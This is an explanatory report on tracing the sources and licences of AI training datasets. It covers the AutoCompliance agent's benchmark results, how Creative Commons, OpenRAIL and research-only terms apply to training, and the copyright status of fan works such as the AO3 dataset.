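The Explorer lists the licences that dataset creators reported. Mahari and colleagues assume that creators have some copyright in their datasets, but warn that this depends on the source and on what the creators added. The Explorer therefore would not show that a creator had put a licence on somebody else's text, though users can start checking from its list of sources.

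The licence scanner ScanCode compares files with an index of more than 32,000 licence texts and variants. It can find a licence that the label omits, or show that a licence text is missing. For example, Jewitt and colleagues scanned all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and found no full copy of the Apache licence. But ScanCode cannot identify who wrote the stories in a data file or trace a dataset back to earlier ones. Commercial tools that trace dependencies, such as Black Duck, rely on the component lists that programmers use to install software. Developers instead list a model's training data in Hugging Face tags, and name the models an application uses in its code.

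A bill of materials is a structured list of components. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) identifies SPDX and CycloneDX as widely used formats for software bills of materials. Both can now also describe AI models and datasets, so a computer could in principle read a model's whole lineage. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends recording dataset identifiers and tying them cryptographically to the model, so the list does not have to contain the data and sensitive text stays private.

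These formats are only as useful as the information people put in them. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic generator to produce bills for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. A licence appeared in 73.14% of the bills and dataset information in 39.35%. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that went beyond placeholder text. Some fields, such as intended use, were empty in every bill, which may reflect limits in the generator as well as incomplete model cards. Even a filled dataset field can be incomplete. The 21 dataset tags on all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, would fill the field but omit the model's Reddit data.

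*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that cards and bills of materials describe individual items without connecting them into a chain. Developers may also stay silent because data licences forbid disclosure, or because they want to protect trade secrets or fear being sued. The paper proposes signed statements that confirm particular facts about a model's sources without revealing the rest.

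### An AI agent against lawyers

Kim and colleagues at LG AI Research built AutoCompliance, an AI agent that automates the whole trace. Given a dataset's web address, it looks for the licence terms and the sources, then searches each source in the same way until it finds no more. It rates each item from 1 to 5 on criteria such as the right to modify the data, limits on territory and the presence of personal information. On each criterion, it gives the whole collection the lowest rating that any source received.

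This is close to the intersection rule, but AutoCompliance then combines the criteria using fixed weights, so a good rating on one can partly offset a bad rating on another. The exception is whether any licence to use the data exists, which determines the risk class directly.

To test the agent, Kim and colleagues drew 216 datasets at random from the 1,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. Five legal experts searched for each dataset's sources and licence terms, then discussed their answers and agreed on a reference list. Five lawyers with training in similar work also did the task, dividing the datasets among themselves. An answer's score is the number of items it shares with the reference list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the reference list has four sources and a lawyer finds three of them plus a wrong one, the score is 3/5, or 60%.

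| | Score on sources | Score on licence terms | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCompliance | 81.04% | 95.83% | 53.1 seconds | $0.29 |
| Lawyers | 64.19% | 87.73% | 2,418 seconds | $207 |
| Perplexity Pro | 28.24% | 22.22% | Not reported | Not reported |
| ChatGPT-4o | 25.00% | 39.81% | Not reported | Not reported |

The agent did better than lawyers working alone, but both were scored against the answers of a group of experts working together. The score also falls when someone adds a wrong source, so Kim and colleagues go too far in concluding that human experts overlook more than 35% of the sources. The $0.29 covers only 53 seconds of computer rental, not the cost of developing the agent or having someone check its work. The two chatbots were versions from September 2024, so their results are a poor guide to what general-purpose models can do now.

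The test also covers popular datasets, which may be better documented than most, and it scores only the sources that creators used directly. In a longer trace, missing one of these direct sources means missing everything behind it too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread this way, and that their framework does not yet account for uncertainty in what the agent collects.

They then ran AutoCompliance on 3,612 datasets, most of them among the most downloaded on Hugging Face. It examined 17,429 items, including the datasets' sources, and found licence terms for 8,072. People checked the rest and found that most of the missing terms were not available online. Going by their own licences, 2,852 datasets allowed commercial use, but only 605 of those (21%) still did after their sources were traced.

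The figure of 605 rests on LG's risk scores, not on court decisions. The framework counts restrictions in the terms of AI models and software, some of which may not bind people who never agreed to them, so the true number could be higher. It could also be lower, because a dataset with no documented sources keeps the rating of its own label. AutoCompliance found no sources for 1,526 of the 3,612 datasets, and some of those presumably had sources that nobody wrote down. The drop is still so large that a company would be unwise to rely on a commercial label without tracing the dataset's sources.

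Li and colleagues' newer tracer uses GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to read project pages, code repositories, blogs and papers. Starting from 83 widely used datasets, it mapped 430 datasets and 971 links between them. For each link it records the source, how the new dataset used that source, a confidence level and the supporting evidence, and it sends low-confidence links to a person for review. Someone tracing by hand could usefully record the same four things.

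The tracer does not assess licences, however, and it stops at datasets released before 2020. That limit is reasonable for studying how recent datasets developed, but it is poorly suited to copyright, which lasts far longer. Both systems rely on published documentation, so they cannot find a source that a dataset's creator forgot to list or chose to hide.

### When to stop, and what to write down

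Most traces are short. When Kim and colleagues' agent found any sources for a dataset, the longest chain averaged 2.22 steps, though one ran to 16. A developer can stop following a branch when it reaches someone who owned the text and gave clear terms, or text whose copyright has expired.

It also makes sense to stop tracing when further work could not change the decision. If a company needs commercial rights and a source it cannot remove forbids commercial use, the licences on the other sources no longer matter. If it can remove the source, it should do so and continue tracing the rest. The text in a web crawl belongs to millions of owners, whom nobody can check one by one, so the last practical step is usually to identify the websites or the kind of material and judge the text on that basis.

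Other branches simply run out, because a page has gone, the description is vague or nobody replies. The developer should record these as unresolved and never fill the gap with a guess. Jewitt and colleagues advise treating any missing or conflicting terms as a risk, and treating a model's failure to declare its training data as a risk in itself. Part of the record for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 might look like this:

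| Source | Evidence so far | Status | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments, 2015–2018 | In the card's training table but not among the declared datasets | Terms not yet checked | The compiler's licence, Reddit's terms and the position of the people who wrote the comments |
| simple-wiki | MIT tag on text from Wikipedia | Conflicting terms | A check against the original pages, then Wikipedia's terms for the text |
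| Nine unlicensed datasets | No licence on Hugging Face | No permission found | A licence in the paper or code repository, or a reply from the creators |
| MiniLM-L6-H384-uncased | Named on the card as the starting model | Not yet traced | Its own card and list of training data |

Each entry also needs a date, a version hash and the name of the person who checked. Mahari and colleagues point out that when a hosting site shows no licence, users cannot tell whether the site failed to record one or the creators never gave one. A note such as "no licence on Hugging Face, on GitHub or in the paper, checked 5 December 2026" removes that doubt and saves the next person from repeating the search. The note should stay with the dataset when someone merges it into a larger collection or trains a model on it, because the new label will not show that the licence is still unresolved.

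## What non-commercial, share-alike and research-only terms allow in training

A developer who has traced a dataset's sources and the terms on each must then work out what those terms permit. Suppose one source is an article from a technology-law blog, such as TechnoLlama's *Creative Commons and AI training*. The blog's Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike licence lets anyone reuse its text if they credit the author, keep the use non-commercial and put the same licence on any adaptation. Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes these licences, had human readers and remixers in mind, and the conditions are much less clear for someone who copies the article once, trains a model on it and deletes the copy.

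Creative Commons offers six licences. All six require attribution, three bar commercial use, two are share-alike and two bar sharing adaptations. The wording below comes from version 4.0, the current version.

### When the licence applies at all

A Creative Commons licence binds people only where they need permission. Under its terms, if an exception such as fair use covers what someone does, "this Public License does not apply" and they can ignore its conditions. If a US court held that fair use covered training on the blog article, the company that trained on it could sell the model without crediting the author, just as it could if the author had reserved all rights. Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation* gives a simpler example. A for-profit university may link from a paywalled site to courseware under a non-commercial licence, because linking needs no permission.

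The developer has to determine whether a copyright exception applies to each act in each country. If an exception covers training on an article but not posting it in a public dataset, the licence conditions still apply to the posting.

In its guide for AI developers, Creative Commons gives two sets of advice. The cautious set is for people who want to follow the licences even where the law may not require it:

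- link to the source of the training data
- put the same licence on a model based on share-alike text
- keep every stage non-commercial if any text is non-commercial
- leave no-derivatives text out of training

Creative Commons warns that this cautious advice will probably lead to "overcompliance". Under its narrower legal analysis, attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives terms apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation, while the non-commercial term covers every use that needs permission. The analysis does not support reading a no-derivatives licence as a ban on training, although the cautious advice alone may give that impression.

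For acts that do need permission, the legal analysis works out like this:

| Condition | Copying and training in private | Publishing the text in a dataset | Publishing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | No duty | Credit the author and link to the licence | Credit is due if the model contains the text or adapts it |
| Non-commercial | Non-commercial purposes only | Non-commercial purposes only | Non-commercial purposes only, if the model contains the text or adapts it |
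| Share-alike | No duty | Unaltered text keeps its licence; adaptations must carry the same one | The same licence, if the model is an adaptation |
| No-derivatives | Allowed, even with altered copies | Unaltered text only | Not allowed if the model is an adaptation |

### Credit for millions of authors

Anyone who shares a text must keep the author's name or pseudonym, copyright notice, reference to the licence, disclaimer of warranties and link to the original, where the author supplied these. They must also say whether they changed the text. They may meet these requirements "in any reasonable manner" for the medium, such as by linking to a page with the details.

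A published dataset can credit authors in a few extra columns. An author's name, a web address, a licence code and a note of changes might need 200 bytes, so the credits for five million articles would fill about 1 gigabyte, compared with 25 gigabytes for the articles themselves at 5 kilobytes each. A compiler who still has the names therefore has little excuse for leaving them out because there are too many. Attribution is harder for a developer whose source dropped the names years ago, because a link to that source doesn't identify the authors.

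For a model, the Creative Commons guide suggests a simple link to the source of the training dataset. For systems that look up documents before answering, it prefers a link to the document behind each answer. In May 2026 Creative Commons went further and argued that attribution in AI "must be a requirement". Developers often reply that a language model cannot trace its answers to particular authors, which Creative Commons blames on developers' design choices. Such attribution is a goal for future tools, and the current licence does not oblige a developer to name everyone whose articles shaped an answer unless the answer reproduces or adapts their text.

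Authors can also ask anyone sharing their text to remove their names, and that person must then do so as far as is reasonably practicable. A dataset host can delete a pseudonym from its own files, but not from copies others have already downloaded.

### Non-commercial terms and who is using the text

The licence defines non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Creative Commons applies this test to the use rather than the user, so a use is not allowed or barred just because the user is a university or a company. The limit also covers private copying, because the licence grants the right to copy only for non-commercial purposes. A company that trains a model for its own paid service therefore needs other permission or a copyright exception, even if it never releases the weights.

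Research that earns a company no money is a harder case. If its researchers train a small model on stories under non-commercial licences to measure memorisation, publish a paper and delete the model, their main purpose is to learn something and report it, which fits the definition of non-commercial use reasonably well. If they train the same model to decide which stories to buy for a paid product, the use may still be commercial even though the experiment earns nothing, because the definition excludes use mainly for commercial advantage as well as for payment. The same goes for a model that a company gives away to win customers.

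Creative Commons calls its definition of "non-commercial" intentionally flexible and believes that owners and users rarely come into conflict over it. It cites its own study from 2009, long before companies trained large language models on web text. The study therefore offers little reassurance to a company planning to train on millions of works under non-commercial licences.

Even a small amount of non-commercial material restricts commercial use of the whole mixture. For example, Creative Commons says that a commercially distributed book of essays may not include a non-commercial essay, however little of the book it fills.

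If a company adopts a model that a university trained on stories licensed for non-commercial use, the university's own copying and training were within the licence if it trained the model mainly for research. This is less clear if the company paid for the training or agreed beforehand to take the model. The definition of non-commercial use does not specify whose commercial advantage counts, so an author could argue that the university's work was directed towards the company's.

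If the weights contain none of the stories and are not an adaptation of them, the company copies nothing that belongs to the writers, so their licence does not apply to it. If the weights do contain a story, the lab cannot give the company commercial permission to copy it. Under the licence, the author offers the story directly to everyone who receives it, on the original non-commercial terms. The company may not notice the problem, because restrictive terms are seldom passed on from dataset to model to application.

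Someone who breaks the conditions loses the licence automatically, but gets it back by fixing the violation within 30 days of discovering it. For a dataset, the fix might be to restore missing names or take the files off sale. Nobody has established what would count as a fix for a model that has already been trained on the text.

### Share-alike and no-derivatives terms

Share-alike terms apply only when someone shares an adaptation. Creative Commons' *ShareAlike interpretation* gives the example of an office that may translate a share-alike text for internal use without sharing the translation. Placing an unaltered share-alike work beside unrelated material does not create an adaptation, so a share-alike wiki page in a mixed dataset keeps its own licence and does not change the terms on the other texts.

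Changing a file's format never creates an adaptation under these licences, so a dataset compiler may convert web pages to plain text. Translating a page does create an adaptation, and closely rewriting it as questions and answers probably does too if the rewrite keeps the author's expression.

If a European company copies a substantial part of a share-alike database into a larger one, and Europe's database right gives it rights in the result, the licence treats the new database as an adaptation, but not its individual entries. If the company publishes the new database, the share-alike terms may cover it as a whole, even if the company didn't change any of the text.

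No-derivatives terms allow more in training than their name suggests. The Creative Commons version that also bars commercial use lets people "produce and reproduce, but not Share, Adapted Material". CUHK Library's *Terms of Use* put all the datasets on one of the library's websites under that licence. A researcher could correct errors in one of those datasets and train on the corrected copy for a non-commercial study. They could post the original files or extracts from them, with credit, but not the corrected version.

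Dataset compilers sometimes add their own restrictions. A person who receives a text under a Creative Commons licence may not add terms that limit what later recipients can do with it. A compiler who marks a whole collection of attribution-only articles "research only" is probably breaking that licence, unless the notice covers only the compiler's own contribution.

### Is a trained model an adaptation?

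If a trained model counts as an adaptation of its data, share-alike terms would determine the licence on any public release of the weights, and no-derivatives terms would forbid any such release. Nobody could then publish a model trained on both ordinary share-alike text and non-commercial share-alike text, because the two would require conflicting licences.

The licence defines adapted material as material derived from or based on the original, in which the original is "translated, altered, arranged, transformed, or otherwise modified in a manner requiring permission". The adapted material must itself be subject to copyright or a similar right.

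Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) leave share-alike, non-commercial and no-derivatives text out of the data for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model. They acknowledge that the law is unsettled and exclude this text as a precaution. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* argues that training can be seen as transforming or translating text into weights, and that because models sometimes memorise passages, at least some of the data survives in the model in a transformed form.

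The opposing argument is that a model learns things that copyright does not protect. Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) describes training as identifying facts, ideas, patterns and statistical relationships. The owners of *Star Wars* can stop people selling their own version of the film, but they do not own the idea of people fighting in space. By the same reasoning, a table of how often each word appears in a novel is based on the novel without being an adaptation of it. It is also unclear whether copyright can protect weights, which a training algorithm sets. If neither copyright nor a similar right covers them, they fall outside the definition.

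Memorisation weakens this argument for particular works. Creative Commons says in its guide that memorisation is generally uncommon, but that it can currently be detected only by finding outputs substantially similar to the original, so a developer cannot promise that a model has memorised nothing.

A memorised passage would not necessarily bring the whole model under a share-alike licence. Whether weights contain copies at all is disputed. If they do, an article stored word for word looks like an unaltered copy alongside other material, which is not an adaptation. The article's author could insist on credit and on any non-commercial limit for that article, but would have a weaker claim over the rest of the model. That claim would be stronger if the article were stored in altered form.

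The wording of the licence gives more support to the view that an ordinary model is not an adaptation. The GPT-NL argument shows that a model may contain some works in some form, but not that it adapts every text in its training data. No court has settled the question, however, and Creative Commons says in its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) that the licence conditions do not apply to training in many cases but might in others. A company that plans to release weights commercially has good reason to avoid share-alike text if it can do without it.

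*Share Alike and ML*, a report on the website of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, proposes a new licence to extend share-alike to models. Owners would reserve their copyright and then offer AI developers a tailor-made licence. It would give developers broad freedom to train in return for share-alike obligations, which could include releasing the trained model on share-alike terms. There would be less need for this licence if existing ones clearly imposed such obligations.

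If courts decided that models are adaptations, share-alike would mostly constrain people who publish weights. The duty arises when someone shares an adaptation with the public, and a company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells only the model's answers is not sharing the model.

### Why Creative Commons is building a separate tool

Some owners choose a strict licence to keep their work out of AI training. According to Creative Commons, the publisher ACM now recommends the organisation's most restrictive licence, which bars commercial use and sharing adaptations, as a means of control. Creative Commons (2025) calls this ineffective because copyright law often permits training whatever the licence. The restriction may stop people from translating a text without keeping the text out of training. Creative Commons' *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (September 2026)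 still advises owners to choose the most flexible licence that meets their goals.

Creative Commons has also considered rewriting its licences for AI and decided against it. The licences cover only copyright and closely related rights, and people rely on every copy having the same standard terms. Some users see any tool that controls AI beyond copyright as a betrayal of the open movement, while others think such a tool is essential. Under the organisation's trademark policy, nobody may present a work as Creative Commons-licensed after adding limits to the permissions. A developer who finds a dataset marked "CC BY, no AI training" should therefore treat the terms as a custom licence and ask the owner what they meant.

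The separate tool is CC Signals, which Creative Commons launched for public comment in June 2025. Owners would state their preferences about AI use, and developers would follow them because of shared norms. Commenters said that preferences without enforcement would not shift power towards creators, and Creative Commons accepted the criticism. *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals*, published by Creative Commons, reports that by July 2026 the organisation was aiming for legally enforceable tools instead, which a few custodians of open collections would test first. One planned tool would let libraries, archives and similar bodies set conditions on bulk access to their collections, with public-interest uses exempt.

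Creative Commons worked on the first legal tool with open knowledge organisations in Chicago on 2 and 3 November 2026. The first test version, originally due in November 2025, is now due in early 2027. For now, developers have to rely on the existing licences and any separate opt-out an owner has made.

### Behavioural-use licences such as OpenRAIL

OpenRAIL licences (Open Responsible AI Licenses) restrict what people do with a model, but most allow commercial use. A well-known example, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and forbids specific uses, such as giving medical advice, harming minors and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. The bans apply to both private and public use. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must impose the same bans on the recipient.

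The licence probably defines a derivative more broadly than copyright law does, since it includes a new model trained on the first model's outputs to perform similarly. The licensor claims no rights in the outputs, so a person may publish a set of generated stories, but a developer who trains a model on them to imitate the original may have to pass on the licence's bans. These terms also conflict with share-alike licences, which forbid extra restrictions on adaptations.

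CreativeML Open RAIL-M covers a model and expressly excludes its training data, but some uploaders put the "openrail" tag on datasets. The tag refers to a family of licences, so the developer has to find out which version the uploader meant, and then work out what a ban on using "the model" could mean for a file of stories.

### Custom research-only terms

Many companies and universities write their own terms for research data. AboutCode, the project behind the ScanCode catalogue, records a Microsoft licence that allows use "solely for non-commercial, non-revenue generating, research purposes". A hobbyist who trains a free story generator might comply with a Creative Commons non-commercial licence but still break this one, because the generator is not research.

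MS MARCO, which Microsoft built from real questions to its Bing search engine, includes over a million questions and 8.8 million passages from web documents. Its terms are short and hard to interpret. Microsoft describes the collections as "intended for non-commercial research purposes only" and provides them "without extending any license", yet warns that anyone who breaks the terms will lose their "rights to use the dataset". Microsoft adds that it may not own the documents, so even a university that follows the terms has no licence from the people who wrote the web pages.

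Microsoft's terms for the collection differ from a Creative Commons licence. They do not define "research" or "non-commercial", offer no 30-day period to fix a mistake, and make no allowance for copyright exceptions. Microsoft states on the collection's GitHub page that anyone who uses the data automatically agrees to the terms. If a court accepted that as a contract, Microsoft might be able to sue for breach even where fair use covered the copying.

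Microsoft's terms for MS MARCO do not mention trained models. Microsoft says that anyone with questions about using the dataset or "research outputs" in a product should get their own legal review. On Hugging Face, in *Regarding commercial use of this model*, MinoTetsuya asked whether offering a commercial service with a model trained on MS MARCO would break the terms. Microsoft has not settled the question there.

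### NV-Embed-v2

In 2024, NVIDIA released NV-Embed-v2, which, like all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns text into lists of numbers for searching. It led the main public ranking of such models that August. *NV-Embed* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 public datasets used to train it for search, including MS MARCO. NVIDIA labels the model cc-by-nc-4.0 on Hugging Face. The model card, *NV-Embed-v2*, bars use for "any commercial purpose" and refers commercial users to the models in a separate NVIDIA service.

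NVIDIA has not said that MS MARCO is the reason the model is non-commercial. *The Commercial Tax* (Sanchez and Dehnad, 2026) quotes a comment posted on the model's Hugging Face page on 9 May 2025 by an account with an NVIDIA staff badge. The commenter explained that NVIDIA had trained this research model on non-commercial datasets, "so we could not declare it's commercial model", but did not name any dataset. Sanchez and Dehnad identified MS MARCO from the published training list, and they do not treat the comment as a formal company position.

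Their inference is a good one, because NVIDIA has named MS MARCO when explaining how it trained other models. *nv-embedqa-mistral-7b-v2* gives the dataset's limits on commercial licensing as the reason for its different training mix. *llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2* describes a mix that avoids "datasets such as MSMARCO". But the 2025 comment refers to datasets in the plural, so MS MARCO may not have been the only reason.

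NVIDIA seems to have chosen cc-by-nc-4.0 out of caution about terms it had accepted by using the data. The choice doesn't show that a dataset's terms automatically pass to a model. The training mix also included Stack Exchange posts and SQuAD, which carry share-alike licences. If training made the model an adaptation of every source, NVIDIA would have had to release it under a share-alike licence, which cc-by-nc-4.0 is not. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was also trained on MS MARCO, but its developers released it under Apache-2.0.

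NVIDIA's own training is an example of a company doing unpaid research. It published the method and released the model for free, which supports calling the work non-commercial. But it also gained a top ranking and a page that steers commercial users towards its paid services. Microsoft's terms include no guidance on how to weigh these benefits against the free release.

A company that wants to use NV-Embed-v2 in a product is bound by NVIDIA's non-commercial licence, whether or not MS MARCO's terms required it. The licence does not stop NVIDIA from selling commercial rights separately, so whether the company could use the model commercially through NVIDIA's paid hosted service would depend on the contract for that service. Sanchez and Dehnad argue that paying for the service would not lift the restriction, but that goes too far as a general rule.

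Developers of search systems can easily miss a non-commercial restriction. Sanchez and Dehnad examined four leading systems for questions that need facts from several documents. Three relied on NV-Embed-v2 for their best results, and none of those three papers mentioned its licence. In Sanchez and Dehnad's test of 1,000 questions, the best commercially licensed alternative at the time found 2.31 percentage points fewer of the needed passages in its top five results than NV-Embed-v2 did. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, which permits commercial use and came out in July 2026, closed that gap.

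## Fan fiction, fan art and fan wikis: who can give permission

A licence covers only what the person granting it owns, and a fan may own only part of a fan work, or none of it. Fan works are stories, pictures, translations and wikis that fans make about someone else's characters or world. The fan normally has rights in what they added, and the owner of the original may have rights in what the fan borrowed. A dataset builder may therefore need permission from both.

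### The two layers

According to AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ*, fan writers own the expression that is unique to them, just as professional authors do. In a story about the detective in a television series, that includes the wording and any characters and scenes the writer invented. The series owner may own the detective and any dialogue the writer quoted, but cannot claim the general premise, because copyright does not protect ideas.

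US courts protect some characters separately from the works they appear in. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile, the Ninth Circuit asked whether a character has physical as well as conceptual qualities, stays recognisable from one appearance to the next and is especially distinctive. A detective with a famous coat and manner might pass this test, but a stock police officer would not. Fan art often copies more protected material than fan fiction does, because a recognisable drawing reproduces the character's appearance.

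Under section 103 of the US copyright statute, fans who use the original unlawfully can have no copyright even in what they added. In 1982 the screenwriter Timothy Anderson wrote a 31-page outline for a fourth *Rocky* film and discussed it with the studio. He sued after *Rocky IV* came out. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), a federal trial court in California ruled that copyright protected the Rocky characters, that Anderson had used them without permission, and that no part of his outline was protected, including the scenes he had made up.

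In 2023 Demetrious Polychron sued the Tolkien Estate and Amazon, claiming that the series *The Rings of Power* had copied *The Fellowship of the King*, his sequel to *The Lord of the Rings*. A California federal court dismissed the case because his book was an unauthorised derivative work. The estate then won a separate case, in which the court barred Polychron from distributing the book and ordered him to destroy his copies.

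Anderson was pitching a film and Polychron was selling a book, but OTW, which runs AO3, argues that free fan fiction is fair use. AO3's FAQ relies on the US Supreme Court's description of a transformative work as one that adds something new, with a further purpose or different character. Its example is a superhero film retold from the civilians' point of view. If a fan work is fair use, its writer keeps the copyright in the new material.

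Two rulings make it less certain that fan works are fair use. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that new meaning does not by itself make a use transformative when the new work serves much the same purpose as the old one. Giving a work away may not make it fair use either. Axanar Productions raised more than $1 million from fans for a *Star Trek* film it planned to release free, but in 2017 a federal judge in California rejected its fair use defence, and the parties settled before trial. Studios rarely sue over free stories written by hobbyists, so courts have had little chance to decide how far these rulings apply to such stories.

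A short story that shows a series from an unexpected angle has a good fair use argument, while a faithful novel-length sequel has a weaker one. A dataset with millions of fan stories contains both kinds, so no single answer on fair use covers all of them.

The answer can also depend on the country. *AO3 vs AI*, a student post from Canada's Allard School of Law, points out that Canadian law protects non-commercial works that users make from existing material, if they credit the source and their work does not replace the original in the market. German law protects an adapter's original contribution even if the adapter had no permission.

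If a fan writer sues a developer in the United States, the developer might argue that the writer owns no copyright in the story. Section 103 does not limit that argument to the studio. But to win with it, the developer would have to show that the story unlawfully copied the studio's characters. Proving this would be risky because the developer has a copy of the same story, and a studio is more likely than a hobbyist to have registered its works and to have money for a lawsuit. AO3 also accepts stories that use no existing source as fan works, and the argument fails for those.

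### Where a fan's permission would be

Some fan writers give what AO3 calls blanket permission, which lets anyone use their stories in certain ways if they follow the writer's conditions. In its FAQ, AO3 tells people who want to translate, record or repost a story to look for a statement in the writer's profile, tags or notes, and to ask the writer if there isn't one. Anyone who is refused or gets no reply does not have permission. Some writers instead attach a standard licence, such as one from Creative Commons, as AO3 explains in its copyright guidance.

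A developer who has only a scraped copy of the stories may not be able to tell which writers have offered their work under an open licence. The card for nyuuzyou's AO3 dataset, for example, lists no field for author's notes or profiles, where a writer might give that permission.

AO3 also lets writers "orphan" a story, which leaves it on the site but moves it to a shared account and can remove the writer's name. The writer keeps the copyright, so a dataset builder still needs permission but has nobody to ask. The same is true of a story whose writer posted it ten years ago and then left the internet.

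The owner of the original may have a policy on fan works. In 2016, for example, CBS and Paramount published guidelines describing the kind of amateur *Star Trek* films they would not object to. Such a policy makes it safer for a fan to create a work and strengthens the argument that the fan used the original lawfully. But it is addressed to people who make fan works, so a company that copies thousands of those works to build a dataset would have difficulty relying on it.

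### What AO3's terms allow

AO3's terms of service give readers no licence to copy or republish the stories. The site offers a download button, so writers who post there presumably accept that readers will save copies to read, but agreeing to have their stories included in a public dataset would go much further.

AO3's terms still banned scraping stories "in order to commercialize" them on 29 July 2026, when the site last appeared in a tracker that compares versions of the terms. According to the FAQ, the ban covers scraping for commercial generative AI, as well as apps that host AO3 stories or charge for access to them. AO3 generally allows scraping that breaks none of its policies, though OTW may block a bot or ask its owner to stop.

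The FAQ is not part of the contract, which the terms define as the terms themselves plus the content and privacy policies. A company could therefore argue that training a model on a story does not "commercialize" it, and a court would have to interpret the word. OTW's reading is more natural when a company scrapes the site to build a paid product. The ban probably does not cover a university that collects stories for a study.

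nyuuzyou's dataset is harder to place, because nyuuzyou scraped the stories and then gave them away. Other people could have used them in paid products, but the terms ask what the scraper intended. OTW may also have run out of time to sue for breach of contract. The terms require anyone with a claim related to the use of AO3 to file it within a year, and a year has passed since the upload in spring 2025. The writers' copyright claims do not depend on the agreement between nyuuzyou and OTW.

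Writers can "archive-lock" a story so that only people with an account can read it. The Organization for Transformative Works recommends this as some protection against large-scale scraping, but warns that it will not stop every scraper. nyuuzyou collected only public stories, not locked ones. According to Fanlore, many writers locked their stories after the news broke. That kept the stories out of later scrapes but did not remove them from copies people already had. A developer who finds an old copy of the dataset cannot assume that a story's author still wants the story to be public.

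OTW also limits how fast anyone can request pages from AO3. In December 2022 it asked Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of much of the web, to stop collecting from the site, but it could not remove the pages Common Crawl already had. OTW's legal committee told the US Copyright Office that people should be able to opt out of AI training sets.

### FanFiction.Net and Wattpad

FanFiction.Net and Wattpad earn money from advertising, but writers keep their copyright on both sites. A dataset builder has to check what licence writers give each company, whether the company can pass that licence on, and what rules the site has on automated collection. A broad licence might let the company or a partner train models on the stories, but it would not cover an unrelated party who scrapes the site.

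The company can change its rules, so the dataset builder should save the version that applied on the day they collected the data. Even the broadest licence from the writers does not cover the rights of the studios and publishers who own the original characters.

### Fan translations and fan wikis

A fan who translates another fan's story with permission owns the translation, but can license it only for uses the first writer agreed to. If the writer lets anyone translate the story with a link back, that permission does not cover including the translation in a dataset, so the translator alone cannot license it for one.

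Under section 103, a fan who translates a published novel without permission normally has no US copyright in the translation. A permissive licence from the translator therefore gives a dataset builder no rights in the United States, and the builder needs permission from the novel's copyright owner. If the novel is in the public domain, the translator owns the copyright in the translation and can license it alone.

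Many fan wikis have a clear licence. Fandom, which hosts many of the largest, applies a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence to contributors' text by default. A dataset builder can usually rely on this licence for sentences that the contributors wrote, subject to its conditions on credit and adaptations. The licence cannot cover dialogue, song lyrics or passages that contributors copied from the original, because the contributors did not own them.

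The same may be true of some text that contributors wrote in their own words. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the publisher of a quiz book with 643 questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld* argued that the book only tested readers on facts. A federal appeals court ruled that the show's writers had made up these "facts" and that the book infringed copyright. A wiki article that retells an episode scene by scene may infringe for the same reason.

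The closest case to a fan wiki is *Warner Bros. v. RDR Books* (2008), which concerned a printed version of the *Harry Potter Lexicon*, a fan-run reference website. The New York court found that a reference guide serves a different purpose from the novels and is not a derivative work. But it rejected the fair use defence, largely because the book copied too much of J. K. Rowling's wording, and awarded $6,750 in damages. Under this ruling, a wiki with short entries in its contributors' own words is in a fairly good position, unlike one that copies long passages.

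A dataset builder can reduce the copyright risk by filtering out transcripts and quotations. Wikis often keep these on separate pages or mark them with a template, so a program can remove them easily. Under AO3's test for stories in which characters watch or read their own series, a story probably breaks the rules if readers could get a substantial part of the original by skipping the fan's additions. The same test works for a wiki page.

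The permissions needed differ with each kind of fan work:

| Material | Whose permission a US dataset builder may need | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fan story | The writer and the owner of the original | Whether the story is fair use of the original |
| Fan art | The artist and the owner of the character | How much of the character's appearance the artist copied |
| Translation of a fan story | The translator, the writer and the owner of the original | Whether the writer's consent reaches beyond the translation |
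| Unauthorised translation of a published novel | The novel's owner | Whether the translator has rights outside the United States |
| Wiki article in the contributors' own words | The contributors, through the wiki's licence | How closely the article retells the original |
| Transcript or quotation on a wiki | The owner of the original | Whether the quotation is short enough to be fair use |

### The AO3 dataset and the takedown procedure

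The AO3 dataset was one of several that nyuuzyou published. On 15 April 2025, PaperDemon, a site for artists and writers, reported that nyuuzyou had scraped works from seven platforms and posted them on Hugging Face. PaperDemon counted 49,382 artworks and 2,950 pieces of writing from its own site. The AO3 dataset was far larger and had stories in more than 40 languages. In a post titled *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Dataset*, nyuuzyou called it "the most expensive dataset I've created so far".

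Every story on AO3 has a number in its web address, and nyuuzyou packed the stories from each run of 100,000 numbers into one compressed file. A writer whose story was public at the time could find the right file from the number alone. About one number in five led to a public story.

Writers had a quick remedy in US law. A host such as Hugging Face is generally not liable for what its users upload if it promptly removes material after a valid notice from the copyright owner. AO3's *DMCA Policy*, named after the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which created the procedure, sets out what each side must send:

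| | Takedown notice | Counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The copyright owner, or someone authorised to act for them | The person whose upload the host removed |
| Material | The copyrighted work and the address of the copy | The address of the removed material |
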